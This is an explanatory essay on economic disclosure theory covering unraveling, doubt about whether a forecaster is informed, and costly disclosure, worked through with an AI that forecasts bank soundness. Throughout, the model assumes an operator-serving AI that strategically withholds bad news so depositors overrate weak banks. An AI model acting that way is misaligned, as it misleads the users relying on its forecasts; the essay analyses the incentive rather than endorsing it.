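# How uncertainty about a forecaster's knowledge changes the meaning of its silence

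## Why would silence from a forecaster be read as bad news?

Disclosure theory is a branch of economics about people who have information that others want and are free to withhold it. Typical examples are a seller who knows how good a product is and a manager who knows how a firm is doing. Economists in the field ask what a customer or an investor should conclude when such a person declines to answer. The same question arises when a forecaster, human or AI, gives no forecast, since the forecaster may have no idea of the answer or may know it and prefer not to say.

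Suppose depositors ask an AI system how sound their bank is, on a scale from 0 (failing) to 1 (safe). They have no prior information, so they treat every value as equally likely and their best estimate is 0.5. The company that runs the AI earns money from the bank and wants the depositors' estimate to be as high as possible. The AI and its operator together are called the sender, the party that may hold information, and the depositors are called the receiver, the party that draws conclusions from what the sender says or doesn't say. Silence (or abstention) means giving no forecast when asked for one, whatever the reason.

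Assume for now that the AI has worked out the exact value and that the depositors know this. Assume also that it can withhold the value but cannot misstate it, because any figure it gives comes with evidence the depositors can check, such as audited accounts. Economists call this verifiable disclosure.

The classical result in disclosure theory is that depositors who think the matter through will treat silence as a 0. Silence therefore won't keep these depositors at 0.5, and the operator can't use it to make a weak bank at 0.1 pass for an average one.

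### Unraveling with five values

In a simple case, there are five possible values, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, each with a probability of one fifth. If the sender stays silent at all five, silence carries no information, and the silence estimate, meaning the depositors' average estimate after hearing nothing, is 0.5. But a sender that knows the value is 1 can double the estimate by revealing it, so it speaks. Once the depositors realise this, silence leaves only the four lower values, which average 0.375. A sender that knows the value is 0.75 now loses by staying silent, so it speaks too, and the average falls again.

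| Values at which the sender is still silent | Silence estimate | Next to speak |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | nobody |

The sender at 0.5 has no reason to speak at first, because silence already gets it an estimate of 0.5. It has to speak only once the better senders have spoken, which lowers the estimate for those who remain silent. The sender at 0 gets an estimate of 0 whether it speaks or not, so it may as well stay silent. Economists call this chain of inference unraveling.

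The rows of the table are steps in an argument that the depositors work through in their heads, not events that happen one after another. The AI is asked one question, and it either answers or doesn't.

### Why the chain cannot stop halfway

With values spaced more finely than in the table, one might hope that the process stalls somewhere and leaves a group of mediocre senders safely silent. It can't. All silences sound alike, so the silence estimate is a single number, the same for every sender that says nothing. An informed sender compares its own value with that number and speaks if its value is higher. There must therefore be a disclosure threshold, t, above which informed senders speak and below which they stay silent. A sender whose value is exactly t must be indifferent between the two, which requires

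t = the average of all values below t.

But the average of a set of numbers below t is also below t. In the bank example, where values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that average is t/2, which equals t only when t = 0.

Smith proves this for any continuous distribution of values in a set of Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. The slides use the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 report their grades, an employer should expect an average of 2.9 from a student who does not, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better to report. Once they do, the employer's expectation drops to 2.45, and each further step halves its distance from 2.0. For the bank, the corresponding sequence is 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on toward 0.

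The result goes back to two 1981 papers, which prove it in different ways. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a seller of boxes that hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing about a box or make any true statement about it, including a vague one like "at least six apples". A buyer who hears "at least six" concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. The same reasoning holds in general. If sellers of two different qualities made the same statement, buyers couldn't tell them apart and would offer a price somewhere between what the two goods are worth. The seller of the better good could get a higher price by stating its quality exactly, so he would do that instead.

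This version covers hedged forecasts as well as silence. If an AI reports a soundness of "at least 0.4", the receiver assumes it is only 0.4. Silence amounts to saying that the value lies between 0 and 1, so the receiver assumes it is 0. Grossman also stresses that his buyers have no experience with the seller and expect no further dealings. They draw the inference from the seller's motives alone, so depositors could do the same the first time they question a new system.

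Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion by comparing averages. His salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but misreport none, and the buyer then decides how much to buy. The salesman's report must always leave the buyer with an estimate at least as high as the full data would produce, because otherwise he would disclose everything. Across all possible cases, the estimates of a buyer who updates correctly average out to his starting estimate, whatever the salesman's policy. The estimates after the salesman's reports therefore have the same average as the estimates from full data. Since the estimates after his reports are never lower, they can't be higher in any case either, and the salesman gains nothing by concealing data. For the bank, that common average is 0.5. Depositors can overrate a weak bank only if they underrate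 stronger ones, and a sender with a stronger bank would disclose its strength rather than let depositors underrate it.

Milgrom had to rule out an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores everything the salesman says, so the salesman says nothing useful. This is an equilibrium in the loosest sense, because neither side can gain by changing course alone, but the buyer would have to disregard proof. Milgrom therefore requires the buyer to act in his own interest on every report he might receive. That leaves a buyer with an attitude of "extreme skepticism" and a salesman who discloses everything he knows.

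### What the argument assumes

Real sellers, managers and forecasters keep quiet all the time, so somewhere the assumptions must fail. There are five to look at.

1. The receiver knows that the sender is informed.
2. Speaking costs the sender nothing.
3. The sender cannot make a false statement.
4. The receiver knows in which direction the sender wants to push the estimate.
5. The receiver reasons correctly.

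The first assumptions to relax are those about knowledge and cost. Dropping either one alone stops unraveling partway, so silence in the bank example no longer means 0. Grossman assumes buyers know that the seller knows how many apples are in the box. Milgrom observed that his model in effect lets the buyer verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know". He suggested a version in which the buyer cannot tell how much data the salesman has, but left it for others to work out. That version matters a great deal for forecasters, who often have nothing to report and usually can't prove it. Grossman also warned that his theorem fails when disclosure is costly. He told readers to treat his policy conclusion, that costless disclosure needs no law to compel it, with "extreme caution".

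The ban on false statements is less restrictive than it looks, because it amounts to assuming that the sender has some way to prove what it knows. Grossman's sellers could back a true claim with a warranty, so buyers would treat any claim without one as if the seller had said nothing. His example of a claim that can't be checked is a doctor who announces that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. An AI that says "the bank is fine" without offering evidence is in the same position.

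Unraveling starts from the end the sender prefers, so its direction depends on the sender's interests. If the operator had bet against the bank and the depositors knew it, the same table would run from the bottom up, and silence would mean a perfectly safe bank. A sender may also not want to prove its value at all. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) describes a buyer who could prove to a monopolist how much she values a good. If she does, the monopolist charges her exactly that amount, so she gains nothing by proving it and the usual argument no longer holds.

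Silence can also suggest good news when a firm is unsure how its audience will judge what it discloses. Suijs (2001), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Risk Sharing*, models two firms that compete for one investor's money. Each knows its own return but not whether the investor will find that return good or bad for the industry. The model allows full disclosure, but under some conditions it also allows an outcome in which firms disclose relatively low returns and withhold high ones, because a firm with a high return expects to attract money anyway and would rather not risk a bad reception.

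Unraveling can fail because actual audiences may be too trusting, but it can also fail when the receiver reasons perfectly. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026) point out in *Withholding Verifiable Information* that unraveling needs a receiver who responds to every small change in belief. In one of their examples, quality is evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the seller profits only if the buyer takes a premium bundle, which she does when she expects a quality of at least 0.75. The seller can then send the same message for every quality from 0.5 upward. The average quality in that range is 0.75, so the buyer takes the bundle, and no seller in the range gains by being more exact.

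Something similar could happen with a bank if depositors choose only between keeping their money in and taking it out, and keep it in whenever their estimate is at least 0.5. If the AI is silent at every value, their estimate stays at 0.5 and they keep their money in, so no sender gains by speaking. This doesn't happen in the bank example because the operator there cares about the estimate itself and benefits from every small improvement. The case for unraveling is much weaker for an operator that only wants to prevent a run.

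### An AI that cannot keep quiet

So far, unraveling has hurt only senders who wanted to hide something from the people asking. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which unraveling hurts the party the AI is trying to protect. A defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. The AI observes which, then either reveals it publicly and verifiably or stays silent, whichever is better for the defender. An attacker, who knows that the AI has observed the defender's strength, then chooses a major attack, a minor attack or no attack. The table shows what each side gets from each choice.

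| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | defender 0, attacker −2 | defender −10, attacker 3 |
| Minor attack | defender 2, attacker 1 | defender 2, attacker 2 |
| No attack | defender 3, attacker 2 | defender 3, attacker 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker has to act knowing only that the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. A major attack is worth 0.5 to him on average, a minor attack 1.5 and no attack 1. He chooses the minor attack, and the defender gets 2 whether strong or weak.

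When the AI is present and sees a strong defender, it reveals this because the attacker will then not attack and the defender will get 3 instead of 2. The attacker knows the AI would have revealed strength, so it takes silence to mean weakness and launches a major attack. Revealing the weakness would bring on the same attack, so the AI can't prevent it. The defender gets 3 half the time and −10 the other half, an average of −3.5, compared with 2 without the AI.

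The damage arises because the AI decides whether to speak after learning whether the defender is strong. If the defender is strong, speaking gains 1 and harms nobody on that occasion. But because the attacker expects the AI to speak whenever the defender is strong, the defender loses 12 when it is weak. Before looking, the AI would prefer to bind itself to permanent silence, which would restore the payoff of 2. As Mattsson and colleagues note, such a promise isn't credible without a means of commitment, since the AI would have a reason to break it whenever it saw that the defender was strong.

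In the bank example, by contrast, unraveling does not hurt the operator on average. The depositors' estimates average 0.5 with or without disclosure, so the operator's gains on strong banks offset its losses on weak ones. The defender does lose on average, because exposure harms her far more when she is weak than it helps her when she is strong. The game proves that such situations can exist, but its numbers are illustrative and don't show how common those situations are. The result does not depend on the exact payoff of −10. With the other payoffs unchanged, the AI makes the defender worse off whenever a major attack leaves a weak defender with a payoff below 1.

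Whether silence prompts a major attack depends on how certain the attacker is that the AI has observed the defender. A major attack is better for him than a minor one only if he thinks the probability that the defender is weak is above three quarters. If he thought there was only an even chance that the AI had observed the defender, silence would raise his estimate of the probability of weakness from one half to two thirds, and he would stick with the minor attack.

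## How does doubt about whether the forecaster knows protect its silence?

The attacker who thought there was only an even chance that the AI had observed the defender couldn't tell whether the AI was hiding a weakness or had nothing to report. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) uses the same kind of doubt to explain why company managers are often reluctant to release information such as forecasts of annual earnings, which would move the share price without changing what the firm later earns. If unraveling worked perfectly, investors would force managers to disclose these forecasts.

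Other economists soon took up the idea. Farrell (1985) examined the robustness of unraveling in the working paper *Voluntary disclosure*. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed Dye's model into the form that most later papers use.

In the bank example, suppose the AI knows how sound the bank is with probability p, the informed probability, and otherwise knows no more than the depositors do. The depositors know p, but not whether the AI is informed. An informed AI can prove the value or stay silent, as before. An ignorant AI can only stay silent, because it can't prove that it is ignorant. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, calls these assumptions conventional in the literature. The last one is plausible because an AI can produce audited accounts it has read, but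 has nothing to produce if it hasn't read any. Saying "I don't know" proves no more than silence does, so the depositors treat the two alike.

The model also assumes that the AI's chance of knowing doesn't depend on how sound the bank is. The banks it doesn't know about therefore have an average soundness of 0.5, the same as banks overall. If AIs tended to lack data on weak banks in particular, silence would be a bad sign even from an AI that never withholds what it knows.

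A sender may now be silent either because it does not know the value (innocent silence) or because it knows and prefers not to say (strategic silence). Smith points out that a sender who is informed but can't prove it, or who doesn't care about the price, can have the same effect as an ignorant one. The model only requires that some senders stay silent whatever the value is.

### Where unraveling stops

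Suppose 1,000 AIs are each asked about a different bank, with p = 0.9, so 900 know the answer and 100 don't. If all 900 spoke, only the 100 that don't know would be silent, and depositors would give any silent AI's bank an estimate of 0.5. An AI that knew its bank was at 0.1 could then raise that estimate to 0.5 by saying nothing, so full disclosure can't be an equilibrium.

Silence from everybody can't last either, because informed AIs with banks above 0.5 would speak. The silent AIs would then be 450 informed ones, whose banks average 0.25, and 100 ignorant ones, whose banks average 0.5. The average across all 550 is 0.295, so informed AIs with banks between 0.295 and 0.5 would also do better by speaking. The depositors can repeat this reasoning for the AIs that are still silent.

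| Informed AIs stay silent below | Informed AIs silent | Ignorant AIs silent | Silence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 450 | 100 | 0.295 |
| 0.295 | 266 | 100 | 0.244 |
| 0.244 | 220 | 100 | 0.240 |
| 0.240 | 216 | 100 | 0.240 |

The estimates settle at 0.240 here, whereas they fell to 0 when every AI was informed. The 100 ignorant AIs stay silent however low the estimate falls, so they make up a growing share of the silent group as the informed ones leave it. Their banks are average, which keeps the estimate from falling further.

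### Why there is only one threshold

As before, the disclosure threshold t must equal the silence estimate. When the AI always knew the value, no threshold above 0 met this condition. One does now because the AI is also silent when it doesn't know the value. The value averages 0.5 in those cases, which can offset the low values the AI withholds.

With values spread evenly from 0 to 1, a sender is ignorant with probability 1 − p, and informed with a value below t with probability p × t. The informed ones who stay silent have an average value of t/2. Weighting the two groups by their size gives

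silence estimate = [(1 − p) × 0.5 + p × t × t/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t].

Setting this equal to t and multiplying out leaves

(1 − p) × (0.5 − t) = p × t²/2.

The left side is the total loss to ignorant senders, each of whom gets t instead of the 0.5 it would get if it could prove its ignorance. The right side is the total gain to senders who hide bad news. They make up a share p × t of all senders, and each gets on average t/2 more than it would by speaking. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012), in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity*, give a general version from Jung and Kwon that holds for any continuous distribution of values. They too interpret it as a balance between an expected downgrade and an expected upgrade.

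The equation also shows why there is only one threshold. As t rises from 0 to 0.5, the left side falls steadily to 0 while the right side rises steadily from 0, so the two sides are equal at exactly one point in between.

Smith gives another proof, which uses the same averaging idea as Milgrom's argument about the salesman. Suppose there were two equilibria, one with a higher threshold than the other. Every sender that is silent in the higher-threshold equilibrium would get a better estimate there, and every other sender would get the same estimate in both, so the average over all senders would be higher in that equilibrium. But the estimates of depositors who update correctly must average 0.5 in both equilibria, so there can't be two.

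The equilibrium threshold also gives the lowest silence estimate that any cutoff could produce, as Gietzmann and Ostaszewski also note. With p = 0.9, depositors who thought informed AIs hid only values below 0.1 would estimate 0.287 after silence. If they thought the cutoff was 0.5, they would estimate 0.295. The equilibrium estimate is 0.240, and no belief about the cutoff would justify a more suspicious one. Adding a value to the silent group lowers the group's average if the value is below that average and raises it if the value is above. An informed AI hides exactly when its value is below the average, so every value that could lower the estimate is already in the group.

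### How much protection a given doubt provides

The threshold depends on p only through the hiding ratio, k, which is the number of informed senders willing to hide bad news for each ignorant sender who stays silent. In the basic model every informed sender is willing to hide, so k = p/(1 − p). Dividing the balance equation by 1 − p and rearranging gives kt² + 2t − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is

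t = (√(1 + k) − 1)/k.

The same solution gives simple formulas for how often silence occurs and how likely a silent sender is to be informed. In terms of p, the threshold t is √(1 − p)/(1 + √(1 − p)). The probability that a sender is informed and hiding is p × t, which equals √(1 − p) − (1 − p). Ignorant senders add 1 − p, so the total probability of silence is √(1 − p). The chance that a silent sender is informed is therefore 1 − √(1 − p).

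The table is a worked calculation from the model with evenly spread values, not a measurement of any actual forecaster.

| Informed probability p | Hiding ratio k | Silence estimate (and threshold) | Chance of silence | Chance that a silent sender is hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.414 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.240 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.091 | 10% | 90% |

In the last row, 10 senders in 100 are silent, although only 1 in 100 is ignorant. The other 9 are informed senders with banks below 0.091. The hiding ratio of 99 counts everyone who would hide bad news if they had it, and most of them don't have any.

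As doubt about the forecaster's knowledge shrinks, the protection it gives silence shrinks more slowly. Between the second row and the third, the share of ignorant senders falls by a factor of ten, but the silence estimate falls only by a factor of about 2.6. An operator whose AI nearly always knows the answer can still stay silent about the worst banks, because the AI might not have known. The silence estimate approaches 0 only as p approaches 1. If a track record raises p over time, silence gradually becomes worse news.

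The hiding ratio is more useful than p once some informed senders are candid, meaning that they report whatever they know, good or bad. Candid senders are never in the silent group. Suppose p = 0.9 but two thirds of the informed AIs are candid. For every 100 ignorant AIs there are then 300 that would hide bad news, so k is 3 instead of 9. Silence becomes less damaging, and the silence estimate rises from 0.240 to 0.333, even though depositors still believe before asking that the AI is 90% likely to know the answer. A silent AI is now as likely to be ignorant as to be hiding something.

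Because the silence estimate falls steadily as p rises, an observer can infer depositors' belief about p from their estimate. If depositors lower their estimate from 0.5 to 0.25 when the AI says nothing, and they reason as the basic model assumes, they must think the AI knows the answer with probability 8/9. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski similarly infer the market's belief about p from the share price after a silence. They add that Dye's model takes this belief as given and doesn't explain how the market formed it. This gap matters for a new forecasting system, since depositors with little experience of it may disagree widely about p.

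Smith thinks the model fits drug companies well, because their clinical trials produce verifiable results that greatly affect the firm's value and arrive at times outsiders can't predict. He is less sure that it fits earnings guidance, because it is hard to see how a firm could have no worthwhile information about its own earnings.

### Silence is still bad news

This result does not mean that doubt makes silence neutral, though Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017) come close to saying so in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*. They prove that full revelation is never an equilibrium under second-order uncertainty, meaning that the receiver is unsure about the value and also unsure whether the sender knows it. But when they introduce this finding, they describe a manager with bad news who keeps quiet among firms that have no news, and remark that "here silence could be taken at face value".

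If depositors in the bank example took silence at face value, they would keep their estimate at 0.5 and be wrong on average. With p = 0.9, every informed AI with a bank below 0.5 would stay silent. The banks of silent AIs would average 0.295, so depositors would overrate them by about 0.2. To be right on average, depositors have to lower their estimate when the AI is silent, and in the model they do so at every p above 0. Doubt about the AI's knowledge keeps silence from being the worst possible news, but silence still lowers the estimate from 0.5 to 0.414 even when the AI is as likely to be ignorant as informed.

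The doubt most helps informed AIs with the weakest banks. In the example with 1,000 AIs, the 216 that hide have banks with an average soundness of 0.12, but those banks are estimated at 0.24. An AI whose bank has a soundness of 0 gains 0.24 by staying silent, while one whose bank is at 0.2 gains only 0.04. The doubt makes no difference to the 684 that speak, because the estimates of their banks match the banks' actual soundness.

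The 100 ignorant AIs have average banks, but depositors suspect these AIs of hiding something and estimate 0.24 instead of 0.5. Each ignorant AI loses 0.26, for a total of 26, which is also the total gained by the 216 that hide bad news. An ignorant AI would therefore gain a lot if it could prove its ignorance, but the AIs hiding bad news would lose, because they would have fewer ignorant ones to hide among.

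Depositors judge silent banks correctly on average, but they underrate most of the banks whose AIs are ignorant and overrate all of the banks whose AIs are hiding something. As Dye observed in 2015, buyers who later discover that a seller withheld information know they overpaid, and in the earlier models they had no recourse. Jung and Kwon also consider what happens when the bad news reaches investors from another source, which can reveal that an earlier silence was strategic.

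Someone may also profit from the doubt. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, study a company that sells quality certificates to sellers and designs its tests to maximise profit. The most profitable design leaves some sellers informed and the rest uninformed, which is the mixture Dye assumed, and the market ends up with only partial disclosure. A regulator who wanted the market to learn as much as possible would choose a less precise test that more sellers would take, because the market would gain more from unraveling than it lost in precision. So the p that depositors face may reflect a design choice by a company with a stake in the outcome, not just what the forecaster happens to know.

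Which news a sender withholds depends on what it wants. The operator in the bank example always prefers a higher estimate, so it withholds the worst values. Hummel and colleagues also consider managers whose interests are closer to investors', for instance because an overvalued share price would eventually hurt the firm. In their model, such managers disclose extremely bad news and withhold moderately bad news. An audience that misjudges the sender's aims could therefore suspect the wrong values when it hears nothing.

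### When the forecaster knows some things but not others

So far the AI has either known the exact value or known nothing. Real forecasters usually have several pieces of evidence and may report only some of them. Shin analyses this case in *Disclosure Risk and Price Drift* (2006), using a model he introduced in *Disclosures and Asset Returns* (2003). A firm has several independent projects, each of which succeeds or fails. The manager learns the outcome of each project with some probability and can prove any outcome he knows, but investors don't know how many he has learned.

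In the bank example, the projects are ten large loans, each with an even chance of being repaid, and the AI has a 0.8 probability of knowing the outcome of any given loan. Suppose it knows that four loans will be repaid and four will default. If depositors assumed that it reported everything it knew, they would give each unmentioned loan an even chance of being repaid. Reporting all eight outcomes would then lead them to expect five repaid loans, the four good ones plus half of the two unknown ones. By leaving out the four defaults, the AI could raise that to seven. Full disclosure therefore fails here for the same reason as before.

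In the equilibrium that Shin considers most natural, the manager reports every success and no failures, which Shin calls the "sanitization strategy". Depositors who expect this mark down every loan the AI leaves out. The AI mentions a loan only if the loan is good and the AI knows it, which has probability 0.4, so the probability that a loan goes unmentioned is 0.6. The probability that a loan is good but the AI doesn't know is 0.1, so an unmentioned loan has a 0.1/0.6, or one in six, chance of being repaid, compared with one in two before the AI was asked. In Shin's notation, where r is the chance of success and θ the chance that the manager knows the outcome, the general formula is (r − θr)/(1 − θr).

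If an AI lists four good loans, depositors expect five in all, the same number they expected before they asked. If it lists only three, their estimate falls to about 4.2, even though it has told them only good news. If it lists none, they expect fewer than two. Silence about the details of a forecast can lower an estimate just as complete silence does, and the size of the drop depends on how much the audience thinks the forecaster should know. Shin calls the strategy a caricature and notes that more complicated equilibria exist.

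Partial knowledge also changes how an audience should read a vague forecast. When depositors knew the AI had the exact value, a report of "at least 0.4" could only mean 0.4. Xu Jiang's Duke University lecture slides, *Module 4* (2025), present an earlier model by Shin in which such a report is more ambiguous. Suppose soundness can be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, all equally likely, and each value above 0 has a stress test that only banks at or above that value pass. The AI has the result of each test with probability one half. It reports the hardest test it knows the bank passed and says nothing about any the bank failed.

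Depositors who hear "at least 0.4" know the bank could be at 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. A bank at 0.6 leads to this report only if the AI is missing the result of the 0.6 test, which makes the report half as likely as it would be for a bank at 0.4. A bank at 0.8 requires two missing results, and a bank at 1 requires three. The four possibilities therefore have probabilities of 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15, and the depositors' estimate is 0.55. If the AI were candid, the same report would mean it had no results from the harder tests, and the estimate would be 0.7. The more test results the depositors expect the AI to have, the closer their estimate falls to 0.4.

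A sender may still have to reveal some bad news. In *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, Shaofei Jiang (2019) describes a hedge fund that trades with its own money before it opens to outside investors. The investors don't know when trading began, so the manager can leave out the early part of the record. When every version of the record has more bad weeks than good, managers in equilibrium still disclose some early losses that they could have left out. They do so because, if every manager with such a record showed nothing, investors would think so poorly of an empty record that a manager whose results were only slightly bad would do better to show them.

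## What does silence mean when speaking is costly?

Unraveling can also stop when the audience is certain that the sender knows the answer. *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) and *Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) model senders who know the answer but lose something whenever they speak.

In the bank example, let p = 1 and suppose the operator bears a disclosure cost c whenever the AI speaks. A cost of 0.1 hurts the operator as much as a 0.1 fall in the depositors' estimate. The AI now speaks only if its bank's soundness exceeds the silence estimate by at least c.

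If no AI spoke, the silence estimate would be 0.5, and with c = 0.1 only AIs with banks above 0.6 would gain by speaking. The remaining silent banks would average 0.3, so AIs with banks above 0.4 would speak too. The threshold then falls to 0.3, 0.25 and 0.225, halving its distance to 0.2 at each step, and settles at 0.2. Silent banks now average 0.1. An AI with a bank of 0.2 is indifferent, because it gets 0.1 by staying silent and 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 by speaking.

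For any cost c below 0.5, the threshold t satisfies t − c = t/2, so t = 2c and depositors' estimate after silence is c. At a cost of 0.1, the worst fifth stay silent. Suijs (1999), in *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent*, derives the same threshold and observes that nobody speaks once the cost reaches 0.5. Depositors then learn nothing from silence and keep their estimate at 0.5.

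### What depositors can infer

When speaking costs 0.1, silence means that the bank wasn't good enough for speaking to be worth the cost. Depositors know that the AI has the answer, so they can infer from its silence that the answer is below 0.2.

Half of the silent AIs have banks between 0.1 and 0.2, which depositors underrate. If an AI's bank is at 0.15, staying silent leaves the estimate 0.05 too low but avoids the 0.1 cost of speaking. When speaking is free and only the AI's knowledge is in doubt, no informed AI stays underrated, because it can correct the estimate by speaking.

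Depositors would also estimate 0.1 after silence if speaking were free and they thought the AI had a 98.8% chance of knowing the answer. One silent AI in nine would then be ignorant, and its bank could be anywhere on the scale. A silent bank would have about a 9% chance of being above 0.2, which is impossible when the AI certainly knows and speaking costs 0.1. So an observer can't tell from the average estimate after silence which good outcomes depositors still think possible.

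The effects of the two frictions also depend differently on how much the audience already knows. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, recall earlier findings that greater uncertainty about the value makes disclosure more likely when speaking is costly, but does not change its probability when only the sender's knowledge is in doubt. Suppose depositors already know that soundness lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A cost of 0.1 then silences every AI, because even the best result is only 0.1 above the average. If speaking is free and p = 0.9, 32% of AIs are silent, the same share as on the full scale.

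Costly disclosure leaves senders worse off as a group. With c = 0.1, depositors' estimates average 0.5, as they would if no AI spoke, but four AIs in five pay 0.1 to speak, which lowers the operator's average payoff to 0.42. Jovanovic concludes that a free market produces more disclosure than is socially optimal, whether or not the information has purely private value. He would have the government subsidise sales without disclosure, and he finds no support for making disclosure mandatory. He warns that these results seem to depend on special features of his model, especially the assumption that nobody can misrepresent quality.

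### What speaking costs a forecaster

Zhu, in *Verrecchia (1983)*, describes the cost as the damage a firm suffers when competitors, employees or others use what it reveals, and notes that in the model this cost does not depend on the news. Among a forecaster's costs, the cost of preparing evidence fits that assumption best. Suijs considers the auditor's fee a particularly interesting example because audits can make disclosures credible. An AI that needs audited accounts to prove its forecast about a bank would pay roughly the same fee whether the bank is strong or weak.

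A court may penalise silence as well as speech. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, find that when firms risk a lawsuit for withholding unfavourable information, this risk crowds out positive disclosures. If firms with bad news speak up to avoid a lawsuit, silence looks better, and firms with good news have less reason to pay to announce it. In the bank example, an expected penalty of 0.06 on any informed AI that stays silent would reduce the net cost of disclosure from 0.1 to 0.04 and the threshold from 0.2 to 0.08.

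Publishing a forecast can also do harm, for example when a gloomy forecast starts the bank run it predicts. Suppose that publishing a forecast below 0.2 does the operator 0.1 of harm in this way, and publishing a forecast of 0.2 or more does none. If every AI with a bank below 0.2 stays silent, the silence estimate is 0.1. An AI at 0.15 would get 0.05 by speaking and 0.1 by staying silent, so it stays silent, as does every other AI below 0.2. AIs at or above 0.2 speak.

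This harm silences the same fifth of AIs as a cost of 0.1 on every forecast, but no AI that speaks incurs it. The operator's average payoff stays at 0.5. An observer who looked only at published forecasts would find no harm from any of them and might wrongly conclude that speaking is always harmless. Raising the harm to 0.3 would make no difference, because it would still apply only below 0.2. Lowering it to 0.05 would reduce the silent group to AIs with banks below 0.1.

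All this assumes that publication itself causes the harm. Depositors who interpret silence correctly estimate 0.1, which is also below 0.2. If they run whenever their estimate is below 0.2, they will run whether or not the AI speaks, so silence offers no protection and unraveling continues to 0. Speaking can cause a run that silence wouldn't only if publication has some further effect, such as reaching depositors who never asked the AI anything.

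Silence can even be good news about a firm's value when others' beliefs about that value determine whether they harm the firm. Suijs combines a fixed disclosure cost with a model by Wagenhofer (1990), in which an opponent acts against a firm it believes to be worth at least some amount. Suppose firms' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, disclosure costs 0.1, and a competitor inflicts a loss of 0.8 on any firm it believes to be worth 0.5 or more. In one equilibrium, firms below 0.5 pay to reveal their weakness to keep the competitor away, firms above 0.7 disclose to get a better valuation, and firms between 0.5 and 0.7 stay silent. Silence therefore raises the estimate of a firm's value from 0.5, the average for all firms, to 0.6, the average for silent ones.

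### When knowledge is in doubt and speaking is costly

A real forecaster may face both frictions at once. Bertomeu and colleagues show that Jung and Kwon's equation for doubtful knowledge needs only a small adjustment to include a fixed cost. For the bank example, writing s for the silence estimate, the adjusted equation simplifies to

(1 − p) × (0.5 − s) = p × (s² − c²)/2.

If speaking has a cost c, informed AIs stay silent below s + c. The equation for s reduces to the basic model's balance equation when c = 0, and gives s = c when p = 1. Its solution in terms of the hiding ratio k is s = (√(1 + k + k²c²) − 1)/k. The table applies this formula with c = 0.1.

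| Informed probability p | Silence estimate if speaking is free | Silence estimate if speaking costs 0.1 | With the cost, informed AIs stay silent below | With the cost, share of silent AIs that don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.414 | 0.418 | 0.518 | 66% |
| 0.9 | 0.240 | 0.254 | 0.354 | 24% |
| 0.99 | 0.091 | 0.132 | 0.232 | 4% |
| 0.999 | 0.031 | 0.104 | 0.204 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0% |

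At p = 0.9, the cost silences many more AIs but barely changes the estimate, because the extra silent AIs have banks between 0.240 and 0.354, close to the average of the silent group. The cost matters more as p approaches 1. Without it the estimate would fall to 0, but a cost of 0.1 keeps the estimate from falling below 0.1, however competent the forecaster is.

By then a silent AI almost certainly knows the answer, so depositors are mainly unsure how bad the answer is. At p = 1, half the silent AIs have banks below 0.1 and benefit from the estimate depositors make from silence. The other half would rather have depositors know the truth but won't give up 0.1 to tell them.

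### When only the sender knows the cost

The calculation assumes that depositors know c, but they may have little idea what a forecast costs an AI's operator. Bertomeu and colleagues build a single theory around that uncertainty. Each sender knows its own cost, and the audience knows only the distribution of costs. If the cost is always zero, the theory reproduces full unraveling, and if it is a fixed positive number, it reproduces Verrecchia's model. If the cost is either zero or infinite, the theory reproduces the model of doubtful knowledge, because an ignorant sender behaves just like one whose cost is infinite.

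Suppose every AI knows its bank's soundness, but speaking costs half of them nothing and the other half 0.2, so the average cost is still 0.1. When values are evenly spread and no cost is so high that it silences every AI facing it, the silence estimate is the square root of the average squared cost, here √0.02 or about 0.141. AIs with no cost are silent below 0.141 and the others are silent below 0.341, so 24% of all AIs are silent, compared with 20% when every AI's cost is 0.1. In this example, uncertainty about the cost makes silence more common but less damaging, because the silence estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.141. Bertomeu and colleagues prove a similar result for normally distributed costs, where greater uncertainty about the cost reduces disclosure if the average cost is low enough or the uncertainty is already large.

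A single cutoff also no longer separates what AIs reveal from what they withhold. An AI at 0.15 with no cost of speaking will speak, while one at 0.3 with a cost of 0.2 will not. This helps the theory fit actual company forecasts, many of which contain bad news that firms would be expected to hide if there were a single cutoff.

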